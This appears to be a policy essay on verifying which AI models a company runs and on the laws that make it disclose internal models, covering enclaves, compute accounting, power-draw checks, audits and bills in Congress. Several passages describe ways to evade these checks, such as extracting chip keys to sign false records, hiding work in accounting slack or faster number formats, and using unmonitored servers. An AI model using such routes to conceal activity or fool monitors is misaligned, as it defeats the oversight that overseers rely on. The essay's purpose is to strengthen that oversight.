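Fingerprints reveal little about a company's secrets. A large weights file can't be reconstructed from its hash. A competitor might guess a short system prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it, but the developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing. A public log would still reveal when the company changed something.

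Protecting secrets during the checks is harder. With secure hardware, someone has to inspect the software that serves the model, and companies may consider that software nearly as valuable as the weights. An auditor could inspect it under a confidentiality agreement, but the public would then have to trust the auditor. Recomputing the model's outputs requires access to the weights, so for a closed model it would probably have to happen in a guarded room at the developer's site.

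### When the developer owns the hardware

Enclaves protect customers well against a cloud company's software, but a developer that owns the machines can open them and tamper with the chips. According to the AViD account, enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. If a developer extracted a chip's secret key, it could sign false records, and users' software would accept them until the chip's maker noticed and cancelled the key.

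How much protection secure hardware gives depends on who might cheat. It would be a big improvement against a reseller trying to save money, who is unlikely to mount an expensive attack on a chip. A frontier developer has more skill and more at stake, but its employees might expose it, and it also benefits from attestation, which can reveal an insider tampering with its models. According to the AViD account, signatures from chips in a rival government's own data centres are insufficient on their own.

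Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the protocol on hardware from several manufacturers so that users can choose which to trust. But a flaw in any one of those products could leak the model's weights. Tamper-evident enclosures would make an attack riskier to attempt but would not rule it out.

Zero-knowledge proofs largely avoid the problem, because a false proof should fail verification no matter who owns the machine that made it. Rerunning the computation also avoids it if the auditor controls the machines.

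Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a design for rival states that works without a chip that both sides trust. Network taps, devices that copy the data passing between servers, record everything the AI chips do. The inspecting side receives only signed hashes. It then picks records at random, and the operator must supply the originals to be recomputed in an isolated environment on site. Cameras or guards watch the equipment. Cankaya expects the system would have to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically acceptable.

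The design relies on deterrence, since a cheater has to evade detection every time. But a mismatch could also come from a software fault or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. The two sides would need to agree beforehand how to investigate mismatches, or a cheater could blame every one on a malfunction. Cankaya's paper is a working draft that asks experts to find its mistakes, so the design is a long way from use.

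### Proving that no other model exists

Even a perfect proof shows only which model produced the answer it is attached to. Anthropic could have attached such a proof to every answer from its public models in July 2026 without revealing that Model 2 existed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of AI chips from ruling out undeclared ones. Ruling out undeclared uses means accounting for all the work in known data centres and making sure that there are no secret data centres.

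Compute accounting deals with the known data centres. An auditor adds up all the work that the operator has declared and verified, and compares it with what the chips could have done. If almost nothing is left over, there was no room for a large hidden project. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the computing a customer has used:

$$\text{operations} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

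Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed for 30 days. The chips perform about 10²⁵ operations. If the auditor can account for 98% of these, about 2 × 10²³ remain unexplained. That is about 1/500 of the 10²⁶ operations above which a US executive order once required companies to report a training run.

Accounting might reveal the training of a new frontier model or its heavy use by a whole company's staff, but it could not rule out a private variant that a few people use. Suppose an executive uses 10 million tokens a day from a model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. That comes to 6 × 10¹⁹ operations over 30 days, so the unexplained 2% could include the usage of more than 3,000 such executives.

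Real accounts would also be much less exact than 98%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run declared as 10²⁵ operations might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. An auditor who allowed for that difference would make it possible for a cheater to hide a lot of undeclared computation.

Electricity meters provide a weak independent check. The energy an operation uses depends on the data and the number format, both of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, an auditor using power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared format. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format.) In their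 experiments, the schedule least favourable to the auditor hid at least 41%. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, including letting the auditor rerun the declared work, the amount that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9%.

Better hardware could narrow the gap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that would issue receipts for a chip's work and confirm when the chip was idle. The receipts would have to add up to the data centre's total capacity.

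None of this is ready to use against a determined cheater. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and estimated that it would need less than a year. A month later, Baker and colleagues were more cautious, expecting that operators would be able to get around both chip-based and sensor-based checks until there was substantial progress. In May 2026, the AViD account still described many verification methods as not ready for large-scale use.

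Cankaya thinks totals are too coarse and would instead record every run on the monitored chips. An agreement could then allow only registered systems, including those a company uses internally. If inspectors checked 1% of the records, an executive who made 1,000 requests to an unregistered model would almost certainly be caught. But the executive could use an unmonitored server, and a single machine may be enough. Anthropic's comparison for FlashProve ran Llama 4 Maverick on eight H100s, which can fit in one machine.

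Finding such a server would probably depend on people, through whistleblower programmes or staff interviews. Baker and colleagues consider both relatively simple and note that both have precedents. How well they work depends on how many people know about the server and how loyal those people are, and an executive's private model might require only a few people to know.

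## Laws and proposals on disclosing internal and restricted models

No technical check can yet reveal a model that a company keeps to itself, so outsiders depend on the company to disclose it. California has required some disclosure since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. Under both laws, a state office receives regular reports on the risks of internal models, but the public does not. European Union law probably covers many internal models too, though its wording is ambiguous.

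### What the three sets of rules require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The law applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use internally. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

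New York's RAISE Act is now close to a copy of California's frontier AI law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says New York also took its definition of catastrophic risk from California. Unlike California's law, New York's requires large developers to file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years.

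Illinois has since enacted a law on the same subjects, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries this risk. A code of practice explains how to meet those duties, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

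| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Regular reports on internal use | Quarterly risk summary | Quarterly risk summary | A general safety framework, and perhaps a detailed report on the model |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
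| Does the public see them? | No | No | Not in full |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines differ much more than the duties. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The California maximum is less than the combined list price of the AI that two median OpenAI researchers use in a year.

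California, New York and the EU all punish false statements. California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists a similar New York ban that covers both large and smaller frontier developers. The EU can fine a company for giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

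These bans would be hard to apply to carefully worded statements. Anthropic said publicly that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of its research. This matched its private best estimate, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that it was false. It is less clear whether the statement was misleading, given the doubts in the private report. The prosecutor would also have to show that a statement about research speed was a statement about catastrophic risk.

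That last term limits both state laws to the dangers of private models, so they hardly address the advantage these models give their users. The term means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system escaping control. An executive who used a private model to trade shares or plan an election campaign would create no such risk, and the company would have nothing to report.

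### Models for selected clients

A developer must disclose more to the public once outsiders use a model. Kwon and Casper point out that both state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and one favoured client is enough. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. For large developers, the report includes summaries of their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that a system card containing this information satisfies California's rule.

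Some Project Glasswing members were using Anthropic's Mythos Preview for their own security work weeks before Anthropic announced it, which suggests that California's rule required a public report when they got access. But the rule exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and Anthropic could argue that this early access was a trial.

The rule also covers "substantially modified" versions of an existing model, but each large developer sets its own criteria for "substantially modified" in its framework. Fine-tuning a model for one government would probably qualify. Switching off a classifier leaves the model unchanged, so a company might conclude that a client's unfiltered version needs no separate report. Anthropic described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in one system card and named the version behind each result, which is more than the law clearly requires.

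### Does EU law cover a model that only staff use?

The EU's AI Act probably covers a company's internal model if the model is powerful and the staff using it are in Europe. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use". Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's binding articles, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper expect most working internal models to qualify because they have tools and connections to company software. They doubt that the exemption for scientific research would cover a model that speeds up commercial development. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes, unless they pose systemic risk.

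Kwon and Casper nevertheless expect the AI Office to learn little about internal models, because the code requires detailed Model Reports only for models placed on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of recital 97, since if an internal model counts as being on the market under that recital, its developer should have to submit a Model Report too. But a recital cannot create a duty by itself, so a court may have to decide the question.

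The answer matters because a Model Report would contain the most useful information. Maheshwari and colleagues quote the code's requirement to describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including to develop other models. A company could still avoid the question by letting only its American staff use the model.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper argue that these laws are weak because their scope is unclear, assessments fall behind as systems change, and regulators do not know which systems exist.

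Both state laws require large developers to review their safety measures before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A company might argue that 20 researchers running a model all day are still testing it. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could instead depend on what the model does, such as work the company relies on or tasks involving sensitive systems. Regulators would still need the company to tell them what the model does. A threshold based on the total computing a model uses would be easier to check, but it could cover some harmless models while missing dangerous ones.

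Internal models can also change every week, because no customers need a stable version. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks in January, and weekly fine-tuning adds one percentage point each time. After 13 weeks it completes 33%. If the company's own rules treat a change as material only when it is at least five points, no single weekly change triggers a new assessment. The EU code handles this better because extra tools or computing can require an update, but the company still judges whether the change is material.

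The hardest gap to close is the lack of information, because officials cannot demand test results for a model that nobody outside the company has heard of. Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. The ban that enforces the bill also applies only to models that leave the company. New York's register will list developers but not their models.

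Regulators in other industries depend less on what companies choose to disclose. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before testing begins.

### A stronger model, used for three months

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a company starts using a model internally that is stronger than any it sells, then retires it on 30 April without ever releasing it. Both state laws will be in force by then, but the company would not have to produce a transparency report because no third party gets the model.

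If the company's quarterly summaries are due at the end of March and June, the state offices first hear about the model's risks after two months, one month before the model is retired. If the company had started on 1 April and retired the model on 29 June, the first summary could have arrived after the retirement. Neither state requires the test results behind the summary. New York's law applies only if the company develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in the state.

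The public would learn nothing unless the company chose to publish, perhaps even after an accident. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from the state's public records law, and the state's yearly incident reports, which start in 2027, will give only anonymous totals.

So the company could keep the model secret indefinitely without breaking either law, provided it followed its framework and sent its summaries.

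### Two templates for better reports

The laws let companies decide most of what goes into a report. Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four categories and answer the objections developers might raise to each.

| Category | Example of what to disclose | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Where internal models are much better than public ones | Rivals learn of a new model early and may speed up | Tell regulators first and publish after a short delay |
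| Usage | Which tasks models do, and how long they run unsupervised | It reveals how the company organises its research | Publish a general description and give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safety measures | Which monitors exist, and whether anyone has tried to fool them | It shows attackers the weak points | Redact the public version |
| Governance | Who has access, and which uses the company forbids | It may expose poor management | Let outsiders review the details in confidence |

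The researchers want companies to report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. If a company is unwilling to answer everything, they prioritise four questions: how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how much of the change to its training systems a human expert reviews.

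The question about who has access is not on that shortlist, although it is the one most likely to reveal a model reserved for a few leaders. Charnock and colleagues define an internal model by the work it does, so their definition would also exclude a model that only advised a chief executive on politics.

Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, start from the criminal investigator's categories of means, motive and opportunity. A developer would make one argument that a misbehaving model lacks at least one of the three, and a separate argument that a rogue employee does. For the model, the evidence would include its scores on hacking tests (means), its behaviour when it seems to be unwatched (motive) and its permissions (opportunity).

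They expect arguments based on a model's lack of means to be the first to fail as models improve. METR relied mainly on such an argument in judging that the risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-2026.

Their template covers any internal system that is riskier than everything the developer has released, including one that is no more capable but has fewer safeguards. It would therefore cover a helpful-only model kept for executives. They treat a changed system prompt as minor, so a private prompt would be exempt. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it would also exempt a copy of the public model with hidden instructions to serve one person.

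When a new system seriously undermines the previous safety argument, the developer would have 14 days to send the regulator a new argument. Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February, so its report would have been due on 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic published anything. The number of people with access to the model, and their level of access, would go into a confidential annex on insider threats, since a list of access controls could help a malicious employee.

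Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before internal use begins and share it with the staff who can use the model and with selected government bodies. This would close the time gap, but an early card may not contain much. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before making it widely available to staff. The 14-day deadline for a full report is a reasonable compromise if the company also sends the regulator a short notice of the model's existence on the first day.

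### Auditors on the payroll and auditors from outside

A company can report accurately only what it knows about itself. Internal auditors, who are standard in banks and listed companies, check an organisation's controls and report to its board rather than to the managers they audit. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) found hardly any internal auditing of AI developers' governance, and argued that the law might eventually have to require it.

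*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, the systems around it and the company's decision-making. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence about its abilities, but they can delay a release and their results go out of date quickly. Audits of access controls, logs and monitoring stay valid longer and interfere less with development.

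Of the proposals, a systems audit would most clearly have changed the outcome of a documented case, the eleven-month gap in the filters on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. An auditor who used traffic records to list every route to the models, and tested the filters on each, would have found the gap in the first audit. That would have taken at most three months with quarterly audits, or about six months on average with annual ones. The auditor would have missed the gap if they had worked from the company's own list of risks, which left out the platforms.

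In-house auditors may still hesitate to embarrass the people who decide their careers. Gomez and colleagues favour combining a permanent chief auditor with outside specialists who see only what each job requires. The most sensitive material could stay in a "clean room", a controlled environment that auditors enter to examine it.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders find weaknesses insiders miss. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A questionnaire would not have revealed them, because the company could not disclose weaknesses it did not know about.

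Outside auditing is about to become more common. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to create internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

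How much this achieves will depend on the contracts. An auditor who examines only released models would have learned nothing about Model 2, Anthropic's most capable internal model last summer. An auditor whom the company can dismiss at will has a reason to be lenient. The contracts could give auditors access to a complete list of internal models, fix their terms and let them report serious concerns to a regulator without the company's permission. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) makes a similar case for independent monitors inside AI companies and calls for a law requiring every developer to have them.

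### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees can reveal a model that their company has not listed anywhere. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates on any investigation. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in the RAISE Act.

California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably does not cover an engineer who maintains servers and notices that three executives have their own model. The state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but keeping such a model may not be illegal.

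A wider rule could protect anyone, including contractors, who tells a regulator about an internal model missing from the company's reports. It would work best if companies also had to list every internal model, because an employee could then report an omission without having to prove that the model was dangerous. Some reports would be false or malicious, but a regulator could check most of them by asking the company for its access records.

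### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains how they differ.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do the most to regulate internal models. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external use. The government could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

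Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would not have applied to Model 2, because it was not released.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent organisations to check models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which also required independent audits and incident reports but aimed to replace differing state rules with one national standard.

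The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. By comparison, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Model 2 in less than six months.

Here is what the existing laws and the main proposals would produce for the three-month model that starts work on 1 February, if each applied in full:

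| Law or proposal | What the company or government must do | When | Does the public learn of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Send a risk summary to state offices | 31 March | No |
| Charnock and colleagues | Publish a general report and give details in confidence | When use changes significantly | Yes |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Send the regulator a full safety argument | 15 February | Perhaps, from a redacted summary |
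| Stix and colleagues | Give staff and selected officials a system card | By 1 February | Not necessarily |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model | Before 1 February | Not necessarily |
| MONITOR Act's licence | Nothing, since the company never releases the model | Never | No |

### Limiting what insiders can do

Disclosure informs people of an advantage but does not remove it. In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues treat exclusive access as a danger in itself, and they therefore want limits on what insiders can do with a model.

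The proposals begin with rules for the model's own behaviour. They say its published specification should forbid it to help with a coup, and that a model that does AI research should refuse to help anyone evade security or plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. Applying such specifications to internal models would fill a gap in Anthropic's constitution, which covers only the company's mainline, general-access models. However, an executive who can get a helpful-only version of a model can easily ignore its specification.

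Davidson and colleagues therefore want security that works against senior executives too. A company could log everyone's use of its models, including the chief executive's, and keep a copy that no executive can edit. Internal auditors could check that the logs are complete, and any use without the normal safeguards could require a board member's approval. Executives might object that the logs would expose merger plans or legal advice. Auditors could largely address this by checking who used which version and when, and reading the content only if something looked wrong.

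The coup report also recommends that developers disclose how they are using their computing power and share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. Sharing is the only one of these remedies that would directly have reduced Anthropic's advantage from Model 2. It is also the riskiest, since each new user could misuse the model or lose control of an account. Giving auditors, courts and legislators supervised access would create fewer chances for either than giving customers the model, and the company would still not be the only one able to use the model's capabilities.

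Any of these rules could fail against a leader determined to remove them. Davidson and colleagues admit this, but think government oversight and technically enforced contract terms are harder for one person to undo than a company policy.

### The price of disclosure

Paperwork is probably the smallest burden. Suppose a company writes four routine reports a year, each taking one person two weeks, and six full reports on new models, each taking one person twelve weeks. That is 80 weeks of work, or less than two full-time employees. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the burden, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company first has to list its internal models. The list would be useful even if no one required it.

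The few people who understand a model best have little time to spare. If they have to write reports in the first two weeks of its use, they have less time to look for faults. Maheshwari and colleagues would limit this problem by letting developers reuse recent tests and base the length of a report on the change in risk.

Disclosure could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because they don't have to report what they don't find. METR has raised this concern about public disclosure in particular. Confidential review reduces the embarrassment of reporting a fault, and so does a rule that treats faults a company honestly reports more leniently than faults someone else discovers.

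False reassurance is a more serious problem. Anthropic apparently wrote its long, public February report in good faith, yet overlooked the contractors' unfiltered access. More disclosure of the same kind would not have helped readers. Maheshwari and colleagues ask developers to include the best arguments against their own conclusions and to explain every omission. That might prompt someone to notice a gap, but only a check of the systems themselves would reliably find it.

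### Tell the public or tell a regulator?

Confidential reports can be more complete than public ones because they can include test data, weak points and research methods that would help attackers or rivals. METR's reviewers, for example, trusted Anthropic's monitoring less after reading the private version of its August report. A regulator with the same access and enough expert staff might reach the same view. California's office receives only summaries, so it would have to take the company's word for much of the evidence.

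Anyone can challenge a public report. Researchers, customers and rivals can compare different companies' claims, and employees can check the published account against what they know. Charnock and colleagues argue that a written record also makes later dishonesty easier to expose. But the public version has to leave out much of the evidence, and companies will usually decide what to omit.

The strongest argument for secrecy applies to a model's details and gives little reason to hide that the model exists. Anthropic's August account of Model 2 described its abilities, its uses and a few scores, which isn't enough for anyone to rebuild it. A law could require developers to publish the same kinds of facts within 14 days of starting to use a model internally, along with how many people have access and whether any of them can use it without the usual safeguards. The rest could go in a confidential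 report.

Such a rule would have forced the disclosure of Model 2 at least two weeks earlier, and perhaps much earlier, depending on when its use began. It would not have given anyone else access to the model.

Charnock and colleagues warn that rivals might speed up their own work if they learn that a company has a better model in-house. A short delay before publication would reduce that effect. Competitors who already assume that every leading company has such a model, though, would learn little from the notice.

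Confidentiality creates a different problem when the government itself might abuse a model. If only officials who answer to the president know which company has the strongest private model, a president who wanted exclusive access would know which company to pressure, and nobody outside would see it happen. SB 53 partly guards against this at state level. It allows, but does not require, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to send reports to the Legislature as well as to the governor.
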